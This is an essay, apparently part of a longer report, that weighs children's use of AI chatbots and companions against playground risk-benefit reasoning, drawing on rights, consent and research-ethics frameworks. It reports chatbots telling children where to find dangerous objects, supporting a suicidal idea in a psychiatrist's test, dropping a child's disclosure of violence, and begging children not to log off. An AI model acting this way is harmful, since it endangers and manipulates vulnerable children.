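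Frankness involves a trade-off too. If a chatbot tells the ten-year-old that she was wrong to share her friend's secret, she may be upset, and that may lead her to apologise. The benefit then comes from the same thing as the risk, as it does with height on a playground. But the same reply could badly hurt a child who already thinks that everyone hates her. A parent could see from her face that she was hurt and stop, but a text chatbot can only go by what she types.

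## Does the playground argument hold for AI systems?

The playground argument only partly holds for AI systems. It fits homework help fairly well, provided the tool leaves the thinking to the student and someone checks what the student has learned. It fits factual questions less well. It mostly fails for companionship, because a child can rarely notice gradual harm in time to learn from it. But the reformers' point that we should count what children lose through overprotection still applies to all three uses.

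### The argument in steps

Playground reformers did not present their case as a list of premises. Reconstructed from ISO, HSE and Ball and colleagues, it runs roughly like this:

1. Children gain something worth having from the activity.
2. Part of that gain depends on the danger, so removing all the danger would remove part of the gain.
3. Children learn to handle the danger by meeting it in amounts they can manage.
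4. The remaining risk is small, because serious injuries are rare and adults have dealt with the dangers children can't recognise.
5. The person responsible can judge the gain and the risk well enough to compare them, and can correct a mistake later.

The conclusion is that the person responsible should weigh the risk against the benefit and may leave some danger in place even if removing it would be cheap.

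The third premise appears in ISO's claim that graduated challenge helps children "develop internal hazard references". ISO's definition of the term covers mental, emotional and social skills as well as physical ones.

The fourth premise depends on measurement. Ball and colleagues give the low risk of playgrounds as one reason for their approach, and their chart of British hospital figures shows fewer injuries per hour on public playgrounds than in tennis or soccer. Gill, writing for the Van Leer Foundation, puts the risk of injury from rugby at around 50 times the risk from playing on playgrounds.

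The conclusion combines two claims that need different support. Anyone can weigh an activity's benefits against its risks, even if the danger itself does no good. Leaving a danger in place because children benefit from facing it also requires the second and third premises. If the second is false, the owner should remove the danger as they would a loose bolt. If the third is false, the activity may still be worthwhile, but adults have to control how much of it children do.

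### Eight conditions

The third premise depends on the four conditions for learning from danger: the child can perceive it, set its level, get prompt and readable feedback, and recover from failure. The fourth and fifth premises depend on four conditions about the setting, which playground owners can often take for granted:

- **Someone has capped the gravest harms.** A child can experiment on a climbing frame because an inspector has checked for head traps and long falls.
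- **Someone counts the injuries.** Otherwise an owner who has accepted too much risk may never find out.
- **The equipment does not adapt to the child.** A rung stays where it was yesterday, so children can rely on what they have learned and an inspector can test it once for everybody.
- **The provider does not gain from longer exposure.** A council has no financial reason to keep a tired child on the swing.

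Real playgrounds don't fully meet all of these. Britain stopped keeping its national injury database in 2003, and a commercial play centre gains from longer visits. But AI systems fall much further short, and how far depends on the use.

| Condition | Asking for facts | Homework help | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child can perceive the danger | Partly | Rarely, unless tested | Rarely |
| Child sets the level | Mostly | Yes, but often too low | Partly |
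| Feedback is prompt and readable | Sometimes | Yes, if unaided work follows soon | Rarely |
| Child can recover | Usually | Usually | Uncertain |
| Gravest harms are capped | Partly | Yes, in a well-restricted tutor | Not reliably |
| Injuries are counted | No | Yes, through tests | No |
| Equipment does not adapt | Partly | No, but this can help | No |
| Provider does not gain from longer use | Depends who pays | Often, if a school pays | Often not |

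These verdicts are inferences from evidence about each use, because the underlying studies did not test AI systems against the eight conditions. The companionship column describes typical consumer products, and a better-designed product could merit different entries for some conditions.

### Asking for facts

The usual danger of asking a chatbot for facts is believing a wrong answer. Most children in the Uppsala experiment knew that AI could make mistakes, but knowing this doesn't tell a child which answers are wrong. According to *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts evaluate chatbots, children are more likely to judge information by surface cues such as confidence. Confidence is a poor guide because a chatbot can sound equally confident whether its answer is true or invented.

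The feedback a child gets on an AI system's wrong answer depends on the question. A bad slime recipe fails within minutes, but the child may never notice a wrong date for a battle. Either mistake is easy to correct, so recovery is seldom a problem.

Questions about medicines, weapons or self-harm are different. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), a paper presenting a safety test for chatbots used by children, cites research in which even the best-aligned models failed markedly more often with child users than with adult testers. The gaps were especially worrying for sexual content and self-harm. Those models are now old, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a safeguard tested on adults will protect children. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* reports that a consumer group found AI toys could tell children where to find potentially dangerous household objects and how to use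 them.

The second premise is therefore mostly false for factual questions. A child learns no more about volcanoes from a toy that also tells them where to find matches, so the maker should reduce dangerous answers as far as is reasonably practicable. The maker must still weigh risks against benefits, because a chatbot that refused every question about drugs or puberty would also withhold useful answers.

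### Homework help

The students in the Turkish trial overestimated how much they were learning with AI, so they couldn't see the danger. A teacher can easily reveal it by setting five similar problems the next day, to be solved without AI. Students who get them wrong quickly find out that they haven't learned the method, and can usually still learn it.

The same tests let a school measure the harm across a class, which is how the Turkish researchers detected a loss after only four sessions. A school can also buy a tutor restricted to maths, which makes the worst replies less likely. The school gains nothing if students use the tutor for longer than they need to.

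A good AI tutor adapts to the student, which isn't necessarily a problem. A tutor that makes the next equation slightly harder is like a climbing frame with rungs for different heights. Adapting becomes a problem if the aim is to keep the student using the product, since easy praise might do that better than a hard equation.

Students do set the level of challenge, and many set it too low. The second premise also has to be about difficulty instead of danger. With that change, homework help meets most of the conditions if a school uses it well.

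Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots and Your Child* makes a similar distinction in its advice to parents. From age 13, it accepts supervised use for homework and creativity but not "for comfort or feelings". For children aged 6 to 12, it recommends limited use with a parent or caregiver.

### Companionship

Companionship fits the second premise better than the other uses do. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review of how children respond to human-like chatbots, found in all five of its outcome themes that the features enabling beneficial engagement were inseparable from those introducing developmental risk. A company therefore can't simply remove the dangerous features, as a playground operator could fix a loose bolt.

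The third premise is the problem. A child who is becoming dependent on an AI companion may have only pleasant conversations with it. Neugnot-Cerioli explains that teenagers learn from social friction partly because other people's unexpected reactions prompt them to revise their assumptions. An agreeable companion offers fewer of these surprises. Experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) also pointed out that AI companions lack the authentic facial expressions and tone of voice that young people need to learn social skills.

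Children can close the app whenever they like, so they have some control over the level of risk, but they may not notice when that level changes. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) argues that children may start to relate to an AI system socially if it answers them aloud, remembers what they said and talks about feelings. It also cites research in which some teenagers' creative or playful use of companion chatbots developed into strong attachment and overuse. A child who starts by inventing a pirate story with a chatbot may end up talking to it every night without ever having decided to.

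How well children recover is uncertain. A child might lose interest in an AI companion and go back to friends with no lasting effect. But Brookings notes that a toy "friend" could also vanish overnight if the company shut down.

Companies also haven't reliably limited the most serious harms. Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth* describes a test in which psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as a troubled teenager on ten chatbots, including general assistants, companions and therapy bots. Three supported the idea of "crossing into eternity with AI friends". Clark deliberately proposed terrible ideas, so this isn't the rate a typical teenager would encounter, but safeguards against serious harm have to work in such cases.

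Commercial incentives make the problem worse. Neugnot-Cerioli warns that emotional reliance has commercial value if a company profits from keeping its users. A company that charges a flat subscription might spend less on computing if children talked less, but it would still want them to renew.

A young person can also get homework help and look for comfort in the same conversation, as Neugnot-Cerioli observes. The favourable verdict on homework therefore applies only to a tool limited to homework. A general chatbot that a child uses for homework also has to meet the conditions for companionship.

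### Overprotection can do hidden harm too

AI's possible harms are psychological, delayed and hard to measure, but that alone doesn't rule out the playground argument. Reformers believed that overprotection did this kind of harm. If they are right, the damage to a child who never climbs appears years later as anxiety or poor judgement, rather than as an injury treated in hospital. They wanted assessors to consider benefits partly so that these losses would count. Anyone who accepts that reasoning for playgrounds can't refuse to weigh AI's benefits merely because they are hard to measure.

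Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund (2023) argue in *Decline in Independent Activity* that children's loss of independence has contributed to a decline in their mental well-being that began well before the past 10 to 15 years. Two long trends can coincide without one causing the other, and the trials of risky play found only small benefits. But an assessor can take a possible loss seriously without being sure of its size.

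Peter Gray, the psychologist who led that work, extends the argument to the internet in *#121. "Free Range" Offline and On*. He predicts that removing all danger from online play would make it as boring as an over-safe playground. He wants adults to prepare children instead, and recalls that he had to take swimming lessons and wear a life jacket to go fishing alone in a rowing boat. He mentions AI only in passing, so applying his argument to companion chatbots is an inference.

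An example from Ball and colleagues supports the same idea. In 2005 a British institute for recreation managers rejected calls for every child in a public pool to have one-to-one adult supervision. The rule might have prevented some drownings in pools, but fewer children might have learned to swim, leaving more people at risk of drowning elsewhere. By analogy, if adults keep a teenager away from AI companions until 18, the teenager might first encounter a manipulative one with nobody around to ask for advice.

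The analogy is incomplete because nobody has shown that talking to a companion chatbot teaches children to resist a manipulative one, or identified what they would have to practise. A swimming teacher knows what skill a child needs and can check it by watching the child swim a length. Lessons about how chatbots work might prepare children just as well as talking to them.

Companion chatbots may also benefit young people in ways adults overlook. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) sorts young people's uses of Character.AI into regaining emotional balance, creative and "transgressive" play, and exploring identity or social problems. Some of these uses resemble the limit-testing that reformers value in risky play. The categories describe what young people want from the chatbots and don't show whether they get it, but a fair assessment would still list these as possible benefits.

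Another concern is that a ban could send children to more dangerous products. In an invented example, 100 children use a companion with fairly good safeguards. After a ban, 60 stop using companions and 40 move to a product that is *k* times as likely to harm them. Total harm rises if:

40 × k > 100, or k > 2.5

Clark's test suggests that products can differ a lot, since some chatbots supported ideas that others did not. But much depends on how many children move to another product. If only 10 moved, the other product would have to be more than ten times as dangerous. The calculation also ignores any benefit the other children lose and anything they gain by doing something else. In Australia, the early shift from restricted social media to other platforms was small, partly because most children stayed on the restricted platforms.

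### The evidence problem in reverse

PlayPods' *Adopting a Risk Benefit Approach in Play Provision* describes Ball's diagram showing why playground assessors tend to be too cautious. The benefits of play are hard to quantify, while accidents, costs and lawsuits are "all too real". Reformers tried to correct this by making assessors write down the benefits.

With AI, the convenience is easier to see than the harm. A parent can see that the homework is finished or that a lonely child seems happier, but not whether the child is slowly losing interest in other people. An assessor with the same habit of trusting what is easiest to see would therefore be too permissive with AI.

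The figures below are invented and use an imaginary common unit for benefit and harm.

| | Climbing frame | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True benefit | 90 | 60 |
| True harm | 60 | 90 |
| Benefit the assessor sees | 30 | 60 |
| Harm the assessor sees | 60 | 30 |
| Assessor's decision | Remove it | Allow it |
| Better decision | Keep it | Don't allow it |

More generally, an assessor who compares only what is visible will accept an activity if:

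True benefit ÷ true harm > share of harm seen ÷ share of benefit seen

The ratio of actual benefit to actual harm should only have to exceed 1. For the climbing frame, the assessor sees all the harm but only a third of the benefit, so the ratio has to exceed 3, and good equipment gets removed. For the chatbot, the assessor sees all the benefit but only a third of the harm, so the ratio only has to exceed one-third. Telling both assessors to look harder for benefits would help the first but not the second, who has already seen all of them.

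*Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, a post on Haidt's newsletter After Babel, argues that adults made this mistake with social media. They were "in awe of these products", did not recognise the harms as they happened, and could not have known about the delayed ones. The extent of those harms is still disputed, but the argument about AI companions requires only that such harms could go unnoticed.

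However, lawsuits have drawn wide attention to some deaths after chatbot conversations, so the public could overestimate acute harm while missing gradual harm. Parents may also be unaware of a conversation that calmed their child at midnight. Assessors therefore need to ask which effects of each product they are likely to miss.

Studies of benefits can mislead too. After Babel notes that short-term studies reporting benefits, such as less loneliness, usually compare AI with watching YouTube or being alone, not with human company. Comparing AI with being alone is right for a child who would otherwise be alone, but it exaggerates the benefit for a child who would otherwise be with friends.

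After Babel would presume that technologies which radically change childhood are harmful until someone shows they are safe. This would guard against the second assessor's mistake, but when evidence is missing, the presumption determines the outcome. Proving that an AI companion is safe could take studies of tens of thousands of children, and the companion might change before the studies finished. A similar presumption against playground equipment would have favoured the removals that reformers opposed.

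The objection about perception is harder to answer. In Psychotherapy Networker's *The Dangers of a Phone-Based Childhood* (2024), Haidt gives the example of a playground spinner, on which careless children get hurt, though not badly, and learn from this how to handle their bodies. He adds that only children themselves can judge how much risk they are ready for at each moment. They can't make that judgment about a danger they don't notice.

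Supporters of risky play already accept this limit. HSE tells providers to control risks that users can't foresee, and ISO says an assessment should focus on harm that users can't evaluate during the activity. Gray wants children to explore freely online but also wants communities to remove "hazards", meaning dangers that are hidden or easy to miss. If children can't notice themselves gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot, then by these rules adults should prevent that dependence rather than leave it as a challenge for children. None of these sources draws that conclusion about companions.

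Haidt called Gray "the star academic" in the section on play in a 2018 book, according to The Atlantic's *What if It's Not the Phones?*, but the two disagree about phones and social media. They seem to differ mainly about how much hidden harm the technology does. Gray says children have pointed out that they can turn off online bullies but not bullies at school. Children can also turn off an AI companion, but they have little reason to if they enjoy its company.

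Age also matters. The review of human-like chatbots found that several risks are concentrated at stages of development when children lack the mental abilities that would protect them. A chatbot that a 16-year-old can treat sceptically might therefore be a hidden danger to a six-year-old.

### Could someone else notice the harm?

Parents could supply some of the missing feedback. A mother may notice that her son has turned down three invitations in a month, which no filter on his conversations would show. But *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* reports that parents are often unaware that their children use companions at all. The parents it studied often rated a conversation as risky as soon as emotional dependence or self-harm came up, while experts looked at how often such conversations happened and how long they went on. A parent might therefore be alarmed by one sad message but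 overlook that a child spends two hours every night in cheerful conversation with a companion.

A simple record of time spent would help with this without requiring the parent to read anything private. Parents might also rely on such tools too much. Ball and colleagues cite a study which found that protective caps on medicine bottles reduced hospital admissions but also made some parents less careful, to the point of leaving whole medicine cabinets unsecured. The caps were still worth having, and an app that warns parents about chatbots could be too, provided parents don't take a lack of warnings to mean that all is well.

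Monitoring software can check more conversations than a parent can, but it has to check for the right cues. At a workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, participants wrote chatbot replies to a teenager who had fought with a jealous best friend, keeping the practical advice the same but varying the emotional tone, the claims to a relationship and the invented personal history. A filter that checks only for harmful content would pass all the replies, though some would draw the teenager into a closer relationship with the chatbot. Software could rate these cues instead, but researchers would still have to show that the ratings predict harm.

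Detection also has to lead to a suitable response. Egal and Taskin found that the classifiers they examined flag messages in order to block, filter or refuse them. If a child has just revealed something serious, blocking the message could make things worse. A useful monitor would need to alert a trained person who could decide whether to talk to the child, a parent or somebody else.

The AI system is present for the whole conversation, so it could mention that the child has been chatting for two hours or suggest calling a friend. It might also remind the child that it isn't a person, but this may have little effect. Neugnot-Cerioli says many teenagers can think "I know it's not a person" and "it feels like someone" at the same time.

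Chatbots may also drop a concern too easily. In one of Egal and Taskin's tests, an invented child described violence and then took it back, and three of the six chatbots accepted the child's attempt to play it down. Better training might fix this, but a company would still choose what its chatbot says and how often, and it may lose money by sending a child away. By contrast, a climbing frame's owner can't make a bad foothold feel secure to keep a child climbing.

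Changing the chatbot's manner may do more than adding warnings. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a four-week experiment in which more relational AI responses increased signs of attachment among adults. If children respond the same way, a company could reduce attachment by making its chatbot less relational, but this might also make it less comforting.

### What better data or design could change

Some of the failures come from missing data. Nobody can yet compare the benefits and harms of companions well enough to satisfy the fifth premise, and the first premise is uncertain for children who use them heavily. Longer studies that compare companions with human company, as well as with being alone, would help. Routine records of harm would also help, though rare harms would still be hard to detect.

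Companies could fix other failures through design. They could block sexual role play on children's accounts, test safeguards with realistic child users, limit what a companion remembers and stop rewarding staff for the hours children spend on it. These changes would bring companions closer to meeting the fourth premise. A school could similarly fix the weak points of AI homework help by having students work unaided after each session.

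The second premise fails in principle for most factual errors, because being wrong isn't part of what makes an answer useful. The premise holds for companionship in current products, but if somebody built a chatbot that comforted lonely children without making them dependent, there would be no reason to accept the dependence.

Only the third premise would still fail for gradual harm if we had better data. Suppose researchers established that two hours a day with an AI companion raised a child's chance of depression from 10% to 12%. Adults could use that figure to set a limit, but a child who reached two hours would feel no different from one who stopped after twenty minutes. Children may still learn from quicker signals, such as noticing that a companion praises everything they write, but they can't tell from these how the habit will affect them in a year.

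Adults already manage some dangers for children, such as sun exposure. They set limits and insist on a hat rather than expecting children to learn how much sun is safe by burning, and children still get to play outside. If companion chatbots turn out to be worth having, a similar approach might work, but someone other than the child would have to decide how much risk to accept.

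## Who may accept a risk on a child's behalf?

Parents can accept risks that serve the child, and children should have more say as they get older. A council or company can't justify a risk just by showing that total benefits exceed total harms, because the children who are hurt may gain little. Public climbing frames usually benefit the children they put at risk. A companion chatbot might too, but its maker would have to show that the most vulnerable users also stand to gain, and there is little evidence of that.

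### Chosen and imposed risks

People seem to accept more danger from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things others impose on them, such as a power station. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure the difference in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance of risk and benefit through trial, error and correction, so he could use past death rates to estimate what people would accept in future. His results suggested that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit.

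Under Starr's cube rule, doubling the benefit justifies 8 times the risk. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that doubling the benefit justified about 3.5 times the risk when the risk was voluntary and 64 times when it was involuntary. Starr's involuntary curve had rested on only four points, one of which Starr had placed arbitrarily. The new curves also crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between the two kinds of risk. Otway and Cohen still thought that people care about having control over the outcome and being able to avoid the exposure.

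A child who climbs one rung higher has both. A six-year-old who gets a talking toy for her birthday has less, because her parents made the choice. A teenager may choose to open a companion app without choosing to become dependent on it.

Most British children online now use chatbots, and Starr's method would also count this widespread use as a sign of acceptance. That would be a mistake because, as Otway and Cohen point out, records of what people did can't show how they perceived the risks at the time.

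### Three ways to decide

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the US nuclear regulator, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which risks to accept. They published a book on the subject in 1981. The examples in the table apply their categories.

| Method | Playground | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Professional judgement | An inspector or standards committee decides | Psychologists and engineers decide, with little evidence on long-term effects |
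| Precedent ("bootstrapping") | Compare injuries with those from football | Compare with television, social media or an imaginary friend |
| Formal analysis | Estimate rides gained per broken arm | Estimate comfort gained per case of dependence, without reliable figures for either |

Each method of judging acceptable risk favours some interests and leaves out others, so Fischhoff and colleagues call the choice of method a political decision about "who should rule and what should matter". For example, if a company uses television as the precedent, its chatbot will look sociable, but a parent who compares the chatbot with an afternoon at a friend's house will reach a different conclusion.

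Fischhoff and colleagues also conclude that no single number can express acceptable risk, because people choose between options. Two broken arms a year may be acceptable if the alternative is having no swing, but not if putting sand under the swing would prevent one of them at little cost.

They recommend using several methods together and involving the public, partly because outsiders, including children, can know things that experts miss. The Norwegian preschoolers who jumped off the tower roof knew how they used the tower, and teenagers probably know more than their parents about why their friends talk to chatbots at night. But consulting more people doesn't settle whose interests should prevail when they conflict.

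### Risks that serve the exposed child

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000) objects to weighing total benefits against total risks. A polluting factory may benefit a country more than it damages health, but its neighbours bear all the health risk and get a much smaller share of the money. Hansson argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which stronger reasons can override. Except in unusual cases, the only sufficient reason is that the exposure is in that person's own interest.

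The obvious alternatives have problems too. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so minimising expected deaths means sending him. Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to put one man at such high risk. But an absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid driving through a town, and requiring everyone's consent would let any resident veto a neighbour's car.

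By 2003 Hansson had settled on another condition, that the exposure must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving could meet this condition if the people endangered by traffic also benefit from roads and follow the same rules as everyone else.

A free public playground fits this condition well because the same children bear the risk and get the benefit. It fits less well for a clumsy child who gets hurt more often and enjoys the playground less, but that child can stay on the lower rungs.

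A chatbot can have a favourable total and still fail. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 children each gain 1 unit of well-being from a companion, while 50 isolated children each lose 10:

Total = 950 × 1 − 50 × 10 = +450

If nobody could tell in advance who would be hurt, each child would have an expected gain of 0.45, and a parent might reasonably accept the risk. But if the maker knows that isolated children will be the ones hurt, those children's expected result is −10. The other children's gains don't justify exposing them to that harm, so the maker has to change the product for them or keep them from using it.

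A company may profit from a product that carries some risk to children, as sellers of climbing frames do. The risk becomes objectionable when it exists only for the sake of profit. If an AI character begs a child not to log off, the longer session may earn the company money, but the child gets no benefit that would justify the added risk of dependence.

Hansson's condition is vaguer than a calculation, so a company could describe almost any product as part of a system that benefits children overall. A young child can't easily dispute this. Someone independent of the company, usually a parent, has to judge whether the child benefits.

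### Consent and the open future

A six-year-old can agree to go on a climbing frame because she knows what falling is and can come down, but she can't meaningfully agree to let a toy company keep recordings of her voice. Her ability to consent will grow faster for some things than for others. At 14 she may judge the risk of a diving board well and still underestimate how a nightly habit could change her friendships.

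In the 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some adult rights "in trust". Children can't exercise these rights yet, but adults can violate them by closing off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. One of Feinberg's examples was a 1972 US Supreme Court case that allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Leaving school early might suit a child who stays on a farm, but it makes some other ways of life harder to choose.

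A child's right to an open future limits both the risks parents may allow and how far they may go to prevent them. If a parent lets a child climb above concrete, a fall could cause a head injury that rules out many futures. But a child who is never allowed out alone may become an adult who is afraid to leave home. With chatbots, the clearest threats to an open future are suicide and lasting records of private conversations. Dependence is a less certain threat, because a habit that a teenager drops at 16 may have little effect on the choices open to them later.

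No parent can keep every option open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day will probably not become a gymnast, and a child who does a little of everything may not become a violinist or a gymnast. Feinberg's idea is therefore most useful against drastic and irreversible losses. It helps little in deciding whether a swing is worth the risk of a broken arm, or whether half an hour a day with a chatbot is too much.

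### Rights to play and to protection

Article 31 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives children a right to play, and other articles give them rights to protection, including from violence and exploitation. Governments must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration, give weight to the child's views according to age and maturity, and respect parents' guidance in line with the child's "evolving capacities". Nearly every country has ratified the convention, but the United States has not.

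In General Comment 17 (2013), its guidance on play, the UN committee that monitors the convention accepts that some risk and challenge is integral to play and necessary for its benefits. It asks governments to reduce unacceptable hazards and to equip children to look after themselves. It says that the child's best interests, together with children's own experiences and concerns, should guide how much risk to allow. This is close to the playground reformers' position.

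General Comment 25 (2021) covers the digital environment. The committee recognises that children use it to play, learn and find information. But it says that digital devices should not replace children's contact with each other or with their parents, and that the earliest years may call for precautions. It asks governments to ban profiling children for commercial purposes.

These rights can conflict over a single chatbot:

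- **Play and protection.** A teenager may enjoy inventing a frightening story with a chatbot that a protective filter would block.
- **Privacy and protection.** A parent who reads every conversation may catch a reference to self-harm, but may also discourage the child from asking about it.
- **Information and parental guidance.** A 15-year-old may want to ask about sexuality precisely because it is hard to ask at home.

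The committee gives no formula for resolving such conflicts. It appeals to children's best interests but leaves adults to decide what those are, so two governments could follow the convention and reach different rules on companions. But under the convention, governments can't ignore play just because it is hard to measure, and they can't leave children's protection entirely to the market.

### What researchers must ask first

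US rules for research on children are much more specific. They apply mainly to studies that federal agencies conduct or pay for, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices.

| Level of risk | When a review board may approve the study |
|---|---|
| Minimal | With parental permission and the child's assent |
| More than minimal, with a prospect of direct benefit | The benefit must justify the risk and compare at least as well as the alternatives |
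| Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The study must be likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition |
| Anything else | Only after expert and public review at federal level |

Every level normally requires permission and assent, though boards can waive them in some cases. The third level usually requires permission from both parents. Assent means the child actively agrees, so failing to object does not count. A board decides whether the children are old enough to be asked.

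If a university applied to give lonely 12-year-olds a companion chatbot for a year, an ethics board would probably treat the risk as more than minimal. The researchers would have to explain why the chatbot was at least as promising as, say, a lunchtime club. A company can release the same chatbot to the public without meeting these research rules, although other laws may apply.

The direct-benefit requirement resembles Hansson's view, since other people's gain is normally not enough to justify a significant risk to a child. The exception for vital knowledge departs from that view, but the rules keep the extra risk small.

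Applying the rules for research to everything children do would be excessive. A game of football, for example, does not need approval from a review board. Research gets special scrutiny because researchers want knowledge, which may conflict with what is best for the child. A company that earns more when children use its product for longer also has a conflicting interest, so there is a case for some outside scrutiny of the product too, and a stronger one than for a public playground.

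The rules define minimal risk by comparison with the dangers of daily life, which is a weakness when they are applied to new technology. Once most children talk to chatbots every day, a board could treat that exposure as ordinary, even though nobody has established that it is safe.

### Is releasing AI to children an experiment?

Some critics call releasing AI to children an uncontrolled experiment. The description fits in one respect, since nobody knows the long-term results. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story*, an opinion essay on talking toys, reports that no studies have examined the toys' long-term effects on children. The toys can also record anyone speaking nearby, so a visiting friend may become part of the experiment without either family's agreement.

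The comparison is older in engineering. In the 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a social experiment and argued that engineers therefore owe the public information and a chance to consent.

The usual reply is that people adopted most new products without a trial. Nobody ran one before children got bicycles, television or the first swings, and requiring one might have kept bicycles from children for decades. Starr thought trial and error had usually led society to an acceptable balance between risk and benefit.

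But trial and error works only if people notice the errors. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five extra people among 1,000 exposed:

| Chemical | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a rare liver cancer | About 0 | 5 | A doctor treating one patient |
| B: leukaemia | 10 | 15 | A statistician |
| C: lung cancer | 100 | 105 | Nobody |

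Hansson is slightly optimistic about B, because 15 or more cases would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The point still holds for C, which does as much damage as A, but nobody can detect it. A broken arm under a swing is like A, while a small rise in teenage depression from chatbots would be like C.

Leaded petrol shows how long correction can take. American drivers began using it in 1923, and regulators started to phase it out only in the 1970s. It lowered children's IQ by a few points on average, a drop no parent could have noticed in one child.

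Most products have reached children without a trial, but that precedent supports releasing bicycles this way more than it supports releasing AI companions. The lack of trials is also a reason to collect data from the start. An ordinary product launch has no comparison group and no agreed stopping point, so children bear the risk of an experiment from which researchers may learn little.

### What parents say they would accept

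*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (September 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15. The researchers described an imaginary chatbot that joins in pretend play and showed the parents storyboards of two difficult cases.

Five parents generally opposed their children using such a chatbot, three wanted to join in the play, and two wanted to find out how it worked first. Nine feared it would weaken their children's relationships with people. One parent said of the chatbot's unknown effects, "you can't take them back".

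Even so, most saw possible uses. One parent suggested the chatbot could have "healthy disagreements" with a child who finds socialising difficult. Another thought a child with communication problems could practise on it before meeting other children. Several liked the idea of a family game in which the chatbot supplied characters and ideas while the child led the story.

The parents' conditions went well beyond filters for bad content:

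- The company should explain what the AI is trying to achieve and how it works.
- Parents should be able to set time limits, characters and topics, and be present or have strong controls.
- The chatbot should stay inside the game and not become an adviser on real life.
- Parents should get alerts, including when a child seems "overwhelmingly positive" about the chatbot.

The last condition could detect growing attachment, which a distress filter would miss. But such alerts would also reveal a lot about a child's private play, and the researchers did not interview any children about that.

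One parent wanted psychologists to understand the effects first, and also said it would help if many other children were using the chatbot without trouble. Waiting to see how other children fare is a sensible precaution for one family, but if every parent did it, no child would start using the chatbot. And if many parents mistook popularity for safety, a slow harm could spread before anyone objected.

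Parents aren't neutral judges either. Seven of the ten thought the chatbot might make childcare easier, and four of those mentioned keeping children occupied while they did other things. An hour's rest is a real benefit and may make someone a better parent, but the parent benefits first, while the child bears the risk of attachment.

Ten people are too few to represent American parents, and these ten were unusual. Nine had graduate degrees and seven had household incomes of at least $150,000. They had the education, and perhaps the time, to supervise a chatbot closely. A parent who works nights might accept more risk because the child would otherwise be watching YouTube alone, or might refuse the chatbot because nobody would be there to supervise it.

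### Deciding without knowing the odds

Some writers use "decision under ignorance" for a choice made with no information about probabilities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Choices about AI companions are close to this, because there is some evidence, but not enough to say how likely years of use are to help or harm a lonely child. Fischhoff (2015), in *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis*, writes that people must often infer the effects of new technologies long before they experience them. If they infer badly, the harm may far exceed the benefit.

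The precautionary principle allows a government to act against a suspected danger before science has proved it. Hansson defends the principle against the charge that it is unscientific. Scientists rightly demand strong proof before they put a claim in a textbook, but waiting for the same proof before protecting people would be reckless. A cautious regulator judges the quality of scientific evidence as scientists do, but acts on less of it.

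Precaution can be a reason against restricting AI companions as well as against allowing them, because overprotection may also do harm. A regulator who acts on weak evidence that companions do harm should also consider weak evidence that they help.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a government can fully release a new companion, ban it, or test it in a trial. A full release would be worth +100 if companions turn out to help children and −100 if they harm them. A ban would be worth 0 either way. In the trial, a fifth of the children would get the companion, and researchers would stop the trial halfway if it was doing harm.

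| Option | If companions help | If companions harm | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Monitored trial | +20 | −10 | −10 | 80 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in that case. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome chooses the ban, while someone who wants to limit regret chooses the trial, because the ban has a regret of 100 if companions help. Neither rule needs probabilities, but they lead to different choices, so choosing between them is a value judgement.

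If the government is willing to guess the chance *p* that companions help, it can compare expected results:

- The trial beats the ban if 20p > 10(1 − p), or p > 33%.
- A full release beats the trial if 100p − 100(1 − p) > 20p − 10(1 − p), or p > 53%.

The trial is therefore best when *p* is between 33% and 53%, even before counting what the government would learn for later decisions. But this depends on researchers noticing the harm in time to stop the trial. If they can't, the trial scores −20 when companions harm children, and is effectively a full release at one-fifth the size. It then never has the best expected result, because a full release is better when *p* is above 50% and a ban is better when it is below.

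A trial is therefore a good compromise for harms that appear within months, such as lost sleep or fewer evenings with friends. For effects that take ten years to appear, a government has to decide without trial results. Waiting also has a drawback, because a child who is lonely at 12 gets no benefit from a companion that regulators approve when she is 22.

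## How would a children's AI product be assessed, and what do current rules require?

A company could assess a children's AI product on much the same form that a council uses for a swing, with some extra boxes. Some of the most important boxes would stay blank. For a toy that talks to four-year-olds, nobody knows how large the benefits are or how likely the harms that develop slowly are. Lawmakers have mostly banned particular products or content, or told companies to reduce risks. None of the main rules requires a company to compare a product's benefits with its risks.

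### A talking toy for four-year-olds

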